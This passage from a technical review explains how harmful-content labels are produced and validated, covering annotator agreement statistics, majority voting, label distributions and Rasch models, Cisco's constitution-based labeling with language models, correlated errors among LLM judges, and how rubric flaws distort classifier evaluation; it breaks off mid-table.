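Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and each annotator labeled the same 200 tweets from the Davidson dataset. The table reports Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

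| Question | Guidance | Average agreement (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9 | 0.20 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7 | 0.78 |
| Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.5 | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines made annotators agree far more often, but a short definition did not. The group given the short definition also disagreed about much the same tweets as the group asked for personal opinions. Röttger and colleagues infer that annotators with little guidance fall back on their own views. A dataset labeled with a one-sentence definition may therefore contain personal opinions, even if its users think the labels follow the definition. Sang and Stanton cite an earlier experiment in which annotators who were shown Twitter's definition of hateful conduct moved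 partly toward it, but their agreement remained low.

Both approaches are demanding. Prescriptive guidelines have to anticipate many cases, and even very long ones leave gaps. Röttger and colleagues mention that the guidelines for Facebook's moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, were 300 pages long.

Descriptive annotation needs many people for each item. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap and colleagues collected toxicity labels from 641 people, but for only 15 posts. DICES has more items but fewer people per item. Neither design produces a large training set with a representative sample of opinion on each example.

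Experts can disagree too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), board-certified psychiatrists did not reliably agree on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate.

### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Percentages of agreement can be misleading, since two annotators who call almost everything harmless will agree most of the time even if they never read the comments. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

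κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items the two annotators agree on, and p_e is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose Ana and Ben label 100 comments.

| | Ben: hateful | Ben: not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: hateful | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Ana: not hateful | 10 | 75 | 85 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 85 of the 100 comments, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.85. The probability that both would choose "hateful" by chance is 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, and the probability that both would choose "not hateful" is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The expected agreement, p_e, is therefore 0.71, and kappa is 0.14 / 0.29 = 0.48. If each annotator had called half the comments hateful, the same 85 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70. A low kappa can therefore result from a rare label as well as from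 frequent disagreement.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, which is 0.15 for Ana and Ben. D_e is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled among the comments. Ana and Ben gave 200 labels in total, 35 "hateful" and 165 "not hateful", so two labels drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × 35 × 165 / (200 × 199) = 0.29. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.15 / 0.29 = 0.48, almost the same as kappa. Researchers often prefer alpha because it works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and on a graded scale it can treat ratings that are close together as a smaller disagreement.

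Neither statistic measures whether the labels are correct. Suppose the ten comments that only Ben called hateful are harmless remarks that contain swear words. To raise the low kappa, the project's manager tells Ana to count swearing as hateful. Both annotators now label these ten comments hateful, so agreement rises to 95 percent and kappa to 0.86. But the labels are worse, because Ana used to label these comments correctly.

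Low agreement doesn't prove that labels are invalid. If a dataset is supposed to record differences of opinion, near-perfect agreement on contested comments would suggest that the researchers had recruited annotators who think alike.

### How majority voting produces a label

In most datasets, each item's label is the majority vote of several annotators. This works well when nearly everyone agrees. If 90 percent of a population finds an item harmful, the majority vote of three randomly chosen annotators will be "harmful" 97 percent of the time.

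The result is much less stable for contested items. Let p be the share of the population that finds an item harmful. A panel of three returns "harmful" if all three say so or exactly two do:

P(harmful) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If p is 0.6, this is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648. The same reasoning gives the figures for larger panels. The last column shows how often two separately drawn panels of the same size would give opposite labels.

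| Annotators | Label is "harmful" (%) | Two panels disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 48 |
| 3 | 64.8 | 46 |
| 5 | 68.3 | 43 |
| 11 | 75.3 | 37 |
| 101 | 98.0 | 4 |

With three or five annotators, the label for such an item depends heavily on who is on the panel. Moving from three annotators to five costs two thirds more and barely reduces this dependence. A panel of 101 would nearly always match the majority view, but few projects can afford one for every item.

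A larger panel also can't restore the information that majority voting discards. An item that 51 percent of people find harmful gets the same label as one that everybody finds harmful. In DICES, Oesterling and colleagues found rules for most demographic groups that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority had labeled safe. A classifier trained on the majority labels could not learn about those objections.

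The makeup of a panel matters even if the panel perfectly represents the population, because a majority vote can overrule the people a comment targets. Suppose 8 of 100 annotators belong to the group that a comment mocks. All 8 find it harmful, but only 28 of the other 92 do. The comment gets 36 votes for "harmful", so the majority label is "not harmful".

### Label distributions and per-annotator models

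The simplest alternative is to keep the shares. If n annotators label an item and n_k of them choose label k, the label distribution gives each label the value p_k = n_k / n. *Bielik Guard*, the Polish classifier trained on percentages of annotators, is an example. A common way to train on such labels is to minimize the cross-entropy between the annotators' shares p_k and the classifier's predicted shares q_k:

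Loss = −Σ p_k log q_k

For any one item, this is lowest when the predicted shares equal the annotators' shares.

Evaluators can compare the two sets of shares in the same way. According to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in several Arabic dialects, a series of research competitions called Learning with Disagreements uses measures such as the Manhattan distance:

Distance = Σ |p_k − q_k|

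Suppose 60 percent of annotators call a comment harmful, and one classifier predicts a 55 percent probability of harm while another predicts 95 percent. Both are correct when scored against the majority label. The Manhattan distance between the predicted and annotator distributions is 0.10 for the first classifier and 0.70 for the second, so the first scores better on this measure because its prediction reflects the annotators' disagreement.

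Distributions from small panels are imprecise, however. If 60 percent of a population finds an item harmful, a panel of five will split three to two in favor of "harmful" only about 35 percent of the time. The rest of the time, the recorded share will be off by at least 20 percentage points. A distribution also doesn't show why annotators split, so a 60–40 vote looks the same whether they disagreed about values or two in five misread the task.

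Another approach is to predict each person's label separately. The model receives the item x_i and a representation a_j of annotator j, and learns to predict the label y_ij that this person gave:

Predicted label = f(x_i, a_j)

Training adds up the errors over only the labels that were collected, so the annotators don't all need to see the same items. The developer can then combine the predictions to suit the use. Röttger and colleagues describe jury learning, a method that predicts how a group with a chosen make-up would judge a comment. For example, a developer could ask how a jury of mostly women would label a sexist joke.

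Röttger and colleagues also cite work in which models of individual annotators predicted even the combined label better than standard models did. This suggests that individual labels contain useful information that majority voting discards.

The PluriHarms results support learning from a person's own labels rather than inferring them from group membership. A model given only someone's age, race and politics may produce a stereotype of that person's views. But a model that learns from individuals needs many labels from each one, and it will also learn their mistakes and passing moods unless the developer has checked for them.

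### Separating the comment from the annotator

Some annotators call comments hateful much more readily than others do. If three of these annotators label the same comment, the majority label reflects their readiness to call things hateful as much as the comment's content. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, used a statistical model from educational testing to separate how strict each annotator is from how hateful each comment is. Exam boards use similar models to correct for strict and generous markers.

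Kennedy and colleagues asked 11,143 crowdworkers to label 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Instead of a single yes-or-no question, the form had ten questions, each with a graded scale. The many-facet Rasch model combines the answers into one score per comment:

log [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

The left side compares the probability that annotator j gives comment n rating k on question i with the probability of the next lower rating. On the right:

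- θ_n is the hatefulness of the comment.
- δ_i is how much hatefulness it takes to get high ratings on the question.
- α_j is the annotator's severity.
- τ_k is how hard it is to move from rating k − 1 to rating k.

"Severity" is used here as in exam marking, where a severe marker gives low marks. An annotator with a high α_j is therefore less likely to give a comment a high hate rating.

With a single yes-or-no question and δ and τ set to zero, a reluctant annotator (α = 1) has log odds of 0, or a 50 percent chance, of answering yes for a comment with θ = 1. A more willing annotator (α = −1) has log odds of 2, or an 88 percent chance. Three reluctant annotators would give the comment a majority "yes" half the time, while three willing ones would do so 96 percent of the time. In the model, this difference comes from the annotators, and the comment's score is the same in both cases.

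To connect annotators who saw different comments, the researchers had each person label 20 ordinary comments, which overlapped between annotators, and 6 from a shared reference set. The resulting scores range from supportive speech, through neutral remarks and insults, to calls for genocide, so they capture differences in severity that yes-or-no labels lose.

Under this model, annotators with different thresholds should give different ratings to the same comment, but each annotator must apply their own threshold consistently. Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 94 percent for the comment scores. That is high enough to separate comments consistently into five or six levels, but it doesn't establish that the levels measure hatefulness.

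The model makes the strong assumption that annotators all rank comments in the same order and differ only in where they draw the line. This fits an annotator who is generally quick to take offense, but not two groups that rank comments in opposite orders. For example, outsiders may consider a reclaimed slur worse than a cold remark about immigration, while the people concerned think the reverse. A single score would then be a compromise that represents neither group.

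Correcting for severity can also remove useful information from the labels. If members of a targeted group rate comments as more harmful because they recognize threats that others miss, the model will treat at least part of the difference as a low threshold and adjust for it.

### When one annotator finds two answers defensible

All these methods start from a single answer per annotator. But an annotator may consider both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable for a joke whose tone is unclear. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy and proposes asking annotators for a response set, meaning every answer they consider reasonable.

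Suppose 30 percent of annotators think "toxic" is the only reasonable label for an item, 40 percent think "not toxic" is, and 30 percent think both labels are reasonable. If everyone must choose one label and the last group splits evenly, 45 percent will choose "toxic" and 55 percent will choose "not toxic". Guerdan and colleagues compare four ways to summarize annotators' judgments of such an item.

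| Summary | Toxic | Not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of forced choices | 0 | 1 |
| Shares of forced choices | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Answers that at least half consider reasonable | 1 | 1 |
| Shares who consider each answer reasonable | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The shares in the last row add up to more than 1 because some annotators accept both answers. A forced vote can't recover these shares, because the same 45–55 result would appear if 45 percent considered only "toxic" reasonable and 55 percent considered only "not toxic" reasonable. A platform that wants to hide anything at least half of people could reasonably call toxic would hide the comment given the shares in the last row, but leave it up in this second case.

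Forcing raters to choose one label can affect which labeling model developers select. A person and a model may both think an item can be read two ways, but the person picks "not toxic" and the model picks "toxic". This counts as a disagreement even though their judgments are the same. In tests with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that choosing a model by forced-choice agreement could lead to one that performed as much as 31 percent worse than the model their method selected. In a toxicity example from an earlier version of the paper, which tested eight models, the best model under response sets ranked second to last under forced choices.

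Those figures depend on a range of simulated response sets for the human annotators, because the existing datasets contained only people's forced choices. The largest losses came when people and models resolved their uncertainty in different ways. Forced choices can therefore badly mislead developers, who can't know the size of the error in their own project without asking annotators for response sets.

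Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a "maybe" option and telling annotators to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. For labels that already exist, they suggest collecting both a single answer and a response set (every answer the annotator finds reasonable) for a small sample. In their simulations, doing this for 100 items worked almost as well as having response sets for every item. Response sets may take annotators more effort, which would raise the cost.

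### Does a policy need one ruling?

A moderator has to remove a comment or leave it up. Users can reasonably expect similar comments to get similar treatment, and they can't predict a decision that depends on which three annotators saw the comment. Röttger and colleagues add that a written rule is open to criticism. Several of the researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed thought some of their items were genuinely ambiguous but needed one label for each in the next stage of their work.

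These are good reasons to make one decision, but a developer can still keep the individual labels. A platform could publish a rule that hides a comment from children if at least 20 percent of annotators find it harmful, and closes the commenter's account only if at least 90 percent do. Both decisions could use the same stored labels if enough annotators rated each comment to estimate these percentages. With only majority labels, the platform couldn't distinguish a comment that 20 percent of annotators find harmful from one that none of them find harmful.

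Choosing a threshold still leaves open whose objections should count. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's rules, so the system flags anything that any of these groups considers unsafe. This would protect a small group that recognizes a threat others overlook. But the added rules can only make a label stricter. For reclaimed slurs, this would let outsiders who take offense overrule the people who use the words among themselves.

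Disagreement is worth keeping only if it reflects more than raters' mistakes. If 40 percent of the "unsafe" votes on a chatbot's reply come from people who judged the user's message instead of the reply, those votes should not be preserved as real disagreement. A developer can first repeat some items to find unstable answers, correct misunderstandings of the task and rewrite unclear rules. Any remaining disagreement is more likely to come from ambiguous items or a real difference in values, such as the raters' dispute over how private someone's credit history is.

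When annotators disagree because their values differ, a platform that needs one ruling can make the choice openly in its policy and have annotators apply it. If the rubric leaves the question open and the platform takes a majority vote, whichever annotators accepted the work make the decision, and it may change from one comment to the next.

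## Detailed rubrics applied by language models

A platform that writes down its rulings on fiction, quotation and public figures soon has a rubric too long for annotators to remember. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, propose giving the rubric to language models instead, because a model can process the whole document for every conversation. Both work at Cisco, which sells software that screens conversations with AI systems. Their method is prescriptive annotation with more rules than a human team could apply. The experiments show that it made labels more consistent, but provide much less evidence that the labels are correct.

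### What the rubrics contain

Berlin and Swanda write one document for each category of harm and call it a constitution, the term Hsu and Berlin used for their PII rubrics. The constitution for harassment has more than 300 lines. A conversation counts as harassment only if it has all three of these elements:

- a real target, which rules out chatbots and hypothetical people
- hostile personal intent, which rules out criticism and debate
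- targeting behavior, which must be sustained, coordinated or threatening

The document then lists types of harassment, such as stalking, and separates harassment from neighboring categories. Under its instructions, the labeler flags a conversation only when all the elements are "unambiguously present". It ends with worked examples and rulings on edge cases.

To write a detailed rubric, the team merged three older texts: the public description of the category, the human reviewers' workbook and the instructions inside the existing classifier. These sometimes contradicted one another, for example on whether criticism of a public figure's job performance could be harassment. Before the merger, the same label could therefore have different definitions for customers, reviewers and the classifier.

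### Separate labels for intent and content

Each conversation gets two yes-or-no labels per category. The intent label records whether someone tried to cause or obtain harm, and the content label records whether harmful material appeared.

| Intent | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker, and the chatbot refuses |
| No | Yes | A user asks for a summary of a forum thread, and the summary repeats abuse of a real person |
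| Yes | Yes | The chatbot writes the defamatory message |
| No | No | A user asks how employers should handle harassment complaints |

A single label would merge the first three rows. But a consumer chatbot may need to block only harmful output, while a company's security team may want a record of every attempt. Two labels also avoid the choice between judging requests and judging replies, a choice that is one reason OpenAI's labels and AILuminate's are hard to compare.

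Both labels cover the whole conversation, so they can reflect an attempt that builds up over several messages. Neither label records how severe the material is or whether it hurt anyone.

### How disagreements lead to edits

To find unclear passages in the constitution, Berlin and Swanda have models from different companies label the same conversations. When two models disagree, an AI agent looks for the section that caused the disagreement and drafts an edit. A person accepts, changes or rejects the edit, and the models then relabel the test conversations to check that the edit worked. People decide what the category should cover but don't label individual conversations.

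Some of the resulting edits answer questions that shorter definitions leave open. One specifies that a threat quoted in a report is not harassing content, and another that a user who asks a chatbot to improve the wording of a threat has harassing intent.

Like the relabeling that produced GuardZoo, this procedure can't find a mistake that all the models share. Berlin and Swanda also acknowledge that the agent's suggestions sometimes mislead the people who review them.

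### Six definitions applied to the same conversations

HarmBench is a widely used set of harmful requests for testing chatbots. Berlin and Swanda had GPT-5.4 label 392 HarmBench conversations under six definitions, changing only the definition between runs. Four were published definitions (from OpenAI, Llama Guard 3, AILuminate and NVIDIA's AEGIS), and the other two were Cisco's own one-paragraph definition and the full constitution.

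Two definitions of non-violent crime gave different labels to between 20.9% and 58.7% of the 392 conversations, depending on the pair. The category can include copyright infringement, drug manufacture and hacking, and a one-paragraph definition is too short to settle which of these count. A developer who chose a different published definition could get different labels for a large share of the test set.

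For hate speech, the label sources differed on only 3 to 20 conversations per 1,000. Berlin and Swanda attribute this to the concept's clearer boundaries. But HarmBench has no hate speech category, so the sources may have agreed partly because few of its requests involve hate speech.

Four people also labeled the conversations, and their labels for non-violent crime were closest to those GPT-5.4 produced with the constitution. This is weak evidence that the constitution captures the ordinary meaning of non-violent crime, because the people used the constitution too.

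### Three people and three models

Berlin and Swanda then compared three of the annotators with three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1), all using the full constitution. The table gives the number of conversations per 1,000 on which the three raters within each group disagreed on the intent label.

| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
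| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |

The models agreed more often in every category, but the difference was large only for non-violent crime. For harassment, it was about two of the 392 conversations.

Much of the gap for non-violent crime may come from the rule on piracy. The constitution lists piracy as a crime, but only one of the four annotators flagged a request to download a copyrighted film for free. Berlin and Swanda count 100 similar cases. If the annotators disagreed on most of these, a reminder about piracy would have removed most of the gap. Berlin and Swanda argue that retraining annotators after every revision would cost too much.

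In 91 cases, the majority of the annotators and the majority of the models chose different intent labels. Berlin and Swanda found two common mistakes among the annotators. Some filed a conversation under one category, such as financial harm, without considering whether it also belonged in another. Some flagged alarming text that lacked a required element, such as a bomb threat with no identifiable target. These cases are good evidence that the models followed the document more closely than the annotators did.

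### Disagreement in ordinary conversations

HarmBench consists of harmful requests, so the researchers also used WildChat, a collection of about a million real ChatGPT conversations. For each category, they took 200 conversations that Cisco's existing system had flagged as possibly harmful and 1,000 that it had classified as harmless. Six models labeled each conversation twice, once with the one-paragraph definition and once with the constitution. The table shows how many times per 1,000 conversations each model's intent label differed from Claude Opus 4.6's, weighted to reflect how rare harm is in practice.

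| Model | Harassment, paragraph | Harassment, constitution | Non-violent crime, paragraph | Non-violent crime, constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 0.7 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 | 1.0 | 10.1 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 | 0.4 | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 | 5.9 | 19.2 | 5.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 15.3 | 2.8 | 11.5 | 1.8 |

The paper's headline 57-fold reduction is for GPT-5.4 Mini on harassment, where the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.4. The same model's rate for non-violent crime fell by a factor of about 2.6. Berlin and Swanda attribute the improvement to explicit exclusions, such as fiction without a real target and hostility toward the chatbot.

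The weighting makes the low rates easy to misread. Cisco's base rate for harassment is 0.88 percent, so the 200 suspected conversations represent fewer than 9 in every 1,000. A disagreement about one of them adds only about 0.04 per 1,000 to the rate, while a disagreement about one of the 1,000 apparently harmless conversations adds about 1. A rate of 0.4 per 1,000 corresponds to about nine disagreements among the suspected conversations and none among the others. The constitution nearly eliminated disagreements about apparently harmless conversations, but the models still disagreed about some of the most likely cases of harassment.

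Nine disagreements matter because there were few positives. Berlin and Swanda report as few as 16 cases of harassment under the constitution. If Opus labeled 16 of the suspected conversations as harassment, a model that never flagged anything would disagree with Opus at a rate of 0.7 per 1,000, lower than GPT-5.4's rate of 1.0.

Other studies have found the same problem with raw agreement. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge chatbot replies in six languages. When judging the safety of automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, one model gave the same answer across languages 98.7 percent of the time, but its alpha was only 0.09 because it gave nearly every reply the same label. The models were more reliable on overt harms such as violence, where five of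 the six had an alpha between 0.50 and 0.80.

That study also supports using detailed rubrics. Its judges received a short question about whether each reply was safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it, while the other judges mostly accepted it. A rubric that stated whether chatbots may give such advice could have settled the disagreement.

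### The disagreements that remained

With the constitutions, the three strongest models still disagreed 191 times on WildChat, counting intent and content separately. Berlin and Swanda checked a random sample of these disagreements and judged most of them truly ambiguous. The models typically cited real but different provisions of the constitution. More than 30 cases involved role-play about real people, more than 20 involved slurs in possibly educational settings, and more than 15 involved a chatbot that abused its user.

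In one conversation, a user asked how to build a botnet, a network of remotely controlled computers, "for learning" on the user's own machines. The user also wanted it to be as hard to detect as possible. Opus accepted the educational purpose, while the other five models inferred criminal intent. The constitution allows a plausible lawful purpose, but it doesn't specify how skeptical the labeler should be when a user claims one. An instruction to be "highly conservative" doesn't settle this, because two models can interpret it differently.

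In 93 percent of its disagreements with Opus, GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.4 models, flagged a conversation that Opus had not. It reacted to harmful keywords and ignored the exclusions that followed them, so it treated fictional characters as real targets and discussions of stereotypes as hate speech. A developer who uses a cheap model to apply a long rubric may therefore get labels that mostly reflect which words a conversation contains.

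### Why models that agree can all be wrong

Berlin and Swanda use models from different companies because models from the same family may share biases. Choosing different companies may not help much, however. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often models make mistakes on the same items. They convert the average correlation between the models' errors, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

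Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, made errors with a correlation of 0.60 on 300 pairs of replies from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. Together, the three models therefore provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. On another benchmark, models from different companies shared errors about as much as Google's Gemini models did with one another.

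Some of these shared errors may be correct judgments, because Hossain and colleagues count any departure from the dataset's labels as a mistake. The three models agreed with those labels only 71 percent of the time. If the labels are systematically wrong, models that judge correctly will seem to fail together. The models also chose between two replies instead of applying a 300-line rubric, and such a rubric might reduce the errors they share.

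*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) checked models' answers against a better-supported standard, the majority answer of 100 people. Nine models from seven families judged how two sentences were logically related. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time. Their unanimity was good evidence, but they would have been right more than 99.9 percent of the time if their errors had been independent.

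These two experiments did not use detailed rubrics. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) studied judges that apply rubrics and found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. Its possible explanations include overly literal reading, conventions that the rubric doesn't state, and shared training. A longer rubric could state those conventions, but it might not overcome habits the models learned in training.

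A model can also be consistent because it overlooks changes that matter. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, asked seven models whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. The models kept the same verdict 94.5 percent of the time after edits that should have made no difference, such as a change in formality, but changed it only 31.9 percent of the time when they should have, such as after the deletion of a hedge like "may". The study did not cover harm, so these figures may not apply to harassment labels.

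Stable verdicts can also depend on something irrelevant. In *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), two judges in commercial use had a test-retest reliability above 0.95, yet the order of the answers strongly influenced their choices.

### Classifiers that read a policy

A conventional classifier is trained on labels without the rubric used to assign them. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that take a policy as input along with the content. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the developer always chooses the policy and can revise it without retraining the model. Berlin and Swanda tested the smaller version, which performed about as well as much larger models in most of their comparisons.

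OpenAI's own tests were harder because the model had to apply several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched expert-approved labels for every policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an accuracy of 46.3 percent for the larger version and 43.6 percent for the smaller one. Conventional classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples could do better than either.

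Both versions write out their reasoning, which helps a developer see how they reached a label. But OpenAI warns that this reasoning can include language that doesn't reflect the policy supplied, so a plausible explanation doesn't guarantee that the policy produced the label. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which language models often relied on their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in their instructions.

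*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies. At the easiest level, each policy has about 16 separate rules. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29. The hardest level rewrites the policy using invented concepts, so a model can't rely on prior knowledge about safety. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model found exactly the right set of violated rules.

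| Model | Separate rules | With exceptions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

These scores require every rule to be judged correctly, so a model that judged each of 16 rules correctly 96 percent of the time, independently, would score only 52 percent. GPT-5.5's score at the second level implies roughly the same accuracy per rule as at the first, so much of its decline may come from the larger number of rules. gpt-oss-safeguard's score fell too far for the number of rules alone to explain. It did far better when asked about one rule at a time and given the relevant context, which supports Berlin and Swanda's practice of asking about one category at a time.

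The models' mistakes resemble those of human annotators who rely on keywords. GPT-5.5 sometimes mistook statements the chatbot had denied or attributed to someone else for the chatbot's own views. Models also applied an exception because of one suggestive phrase, even when the rest of the conversation showed that the exception didn't apply.

The low scores at the hardest level suggest that models depend partly on familiar ideas of harm, although the invented concepts may simply be confusing. Some apparent mistakes may also be errors in the benchmark's labels, which three language models assigned by majority vote. Experts agreed with more than 90 percent of the labels they checked.

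*AdaGuard* (2026) presents classifiers that must name which rules in a user-supplied policy an AI agent has broken. The mid-sized version judged whether any rule had been broken with 89.3 percent accuracy on one benchmark and 71.8 percent on another.

### When a precise rule is wrong

Even if every model follows a rule perfectly, the rule may define harassment poorly. The first version of Cisco's harassment constitution required the three elements and excluded political criticism of public figures. Tested against human labels on HarmBench, it had an F1 of 0.47 and missed 65 percent of the cases people labeled as harassment. Of its 26 misses, 17 were requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians and 6 involved unnamed targets, as in "bully a child". All four annotators labeled these 23 requests as harassment.

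Later edits raised F1 to 0.65, but the constitution still missed 48 percent of the cases. Some of these misses may be annotator mistakes. The paper measures this improvement against the human labels, but it uses the constitution as the standard when it explains why people and models disagree. If people flag something the constitution excludes, their labels can count as evidence that the document has a gap or that they ignored it.

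Berlin and Swanda also used the constitutions to decide which model was right in examples where the models disagreed. In one, a player had combined the name of a video-game monster with a racial slur. GPT-5.4 labeled the word as hateful content and Opus did not. Berlin and Swanda sided with Opus because the word referred to a monster instead of a racial group. That may be the right reading of the constitution, but a Black player who saw the word might reasonably consider it hateful. Rereading the constitution can't settle whether its rule about targets is a good one.

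Human dissent exposed one omission in the hate speech constitution, which had no rule about genocide denial. One of the four annotators flagged a request for an article arguing that the death toll of the Armenian genocide was grossly inflated. Berlin and Swanda recognized this as a real gap, which disagreement between models might not have revealed.

### Does the rubric define the construct?

Berlin and Swanda could reply that the label measures only whether a conversation violates the written policy. Cisco takes a similar view when it calls the definition "the single source of truth" for classification, labeling and explanations to customers. If the construct is "violates this policy", the rubric can't misdescribe it, because the rubric defines it. Similarly, someone who drives at 60 where the limit is 50 is speeding, even if they endanger nobody.

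This defense has some support in validity theory. Cronbach and Meehl accepted that defining something by the procedure for measuring it, known as an operational definition, can provide a criterion beyond question. The defense also suits enforcement, because a company can point to the rule it applied, and critics of the rule can dispute it instead of each label.

The models' labels still need checking. The policy defines what counts as a violation, but a model can misread it, as GPT-5.4 Nano often did. The policy gave no clear answer in the botnet case, so the label depended on which model applied it.

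Messick rejected strict operationism, the idea that a score defines its construct. He regarded any measure as one of many possible indicators of a construct. Cronbach and Meehl illustrate why with hunger, which a researcher can define as the time since an animal last ate. Someone who wants to know how much the animal needs food won't accept this definition, because it ignores how much energy the animal has used. Similarly, Cisco can define harassment by three elements, but someone concerned about what happens to the targets can ask whether those elements are the right ones.

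The history of the harassment constitution supports Messick's view. If the first version had defined harassment, the 23 requests it missed would not have been harassment, and the rise in F1 would not have been an improvement. Berlin and Swanda could reasonably reply that the revisions brought the text closer to what Cisco meant to prohibit, but that reply makes Cisco's intention the standard, which the text can fail to match.

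The defense supports the statement that a conversation meets Cisco's criteria, if the models have applied them correctly. It leaves several broader claims about harm unsupported:

- **How common harassment is.** Berlin and Swanda note that customers disable systems that block too many legitimate conversations. This is a good business reason to flag only clear cases, but it also lowers the count of harassment without any change in how people behave.
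- **Whether unflagged conversations are harmless.** Under the first version, a request to bully an unnamed child could go unflagged because it had no identifiable target.
- **Whether harassment is rising or falling.** The count can change because someone edited the constitution.
- **Whether blocking flagged conversations protects people.** No experiment in the paper measured distress, violence or any other effect on a target.
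- **Whether annotators who disagreed were wrong about harassment.** The document can show only that they departed from the policy.

The defense also depends on people being able to read the policy. Berlin and Swanda describe the format of the constitutions but don't publish them, because they contain detailed descriptions of harmful behavior and examples that people could misuse. Cisco plans to let customers ask an AI assistant about the rules, which would help them understand a label. But outside researchers and the people whose conversations Cisco's software flags still couldn't check the label against the full definition.

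## How faulty labels change evaluation results

A classifier with 90 percent recall against its labels may catch a much smaller share of the actual harm. This could happen, for example, with the labels that Cisco's models assign under a constitution.

### From a rubric score to a concept score

Suppose a test set has 10,000 messages, 500 of them truly harmful. The annotators follow their rubric perfectly, but the rubric is flawed, so they give a positive label to only 70 percent of the harmful messages and to 2 percent of the harmless ones.

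| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive label | 350 | 190 | 540 |
| Negative label | 150 | 9,310 | 9,460 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

A classifier flags 90 percent of the messages with a positive label and 1 percent of those with a negative label. That makes 486 correct flags and about 95 false ones, so its precision against the rubric is 84 percent and its F1 is 0.87.

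Applying the same two rates to the four groups in the table gives the classifier's scores against the concept. Among the harmful messages, the classifier flags 90 percent of the 350 with a positive label and 1 percent of the 150 without one. That is about 317 of 500, so its recall is 63 percent. It also flags about 264 harmless messages, so its precision is 55 percent and its F1 is 0.59.

In general, let s be the share of harmful messages with a positive label and t the share of harmless messages with one. Let r be the classifier's recall against the rubric and f its false-positive rate against the rubric, meaning the share of negatively labeled messages that it flags. Then:

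Concept recall = s × r + (1 − s) × f

Concept false-positive rate = t × r + (1 − t) × f

Better training can't fix this, because a classifier that reproduced every label would still have a recall of 70 percent and a precision of 65 percent when measured against the concept the labels are meant to capture.

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes a rule of thumb for estimating how much validity remains after an evaluation with several steps, which is to multiply the shares that survive each step. Losses of 30, 20 and 25 percent would leave 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42 percent. The example above fits the rule, since its recall of 63 percent equals 0.70 × 0.90. The rule can fail when errors at different steps are related.

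### When errors don't depend only on the label

The calculation assumes that the classifier's errors depend only on the rubric label. If so, a harmful message that the rubric misses is no more likely to be flagged than a harmless message with a negative label. The assumption is often unrealistic, because the harmful messages that a rubric misses may resemble the ones it covers.

In the best case, the messages that the classifier flags but the rubric labels negative are all harmful, and the messages that the rubric labels positive but the classifier does not flag are all harmless. In the worst case, the reverse is true. The classifier's scores against the rubric are the same in all three rows.

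| Case | Concept recall (%) | Concept precision (%) |
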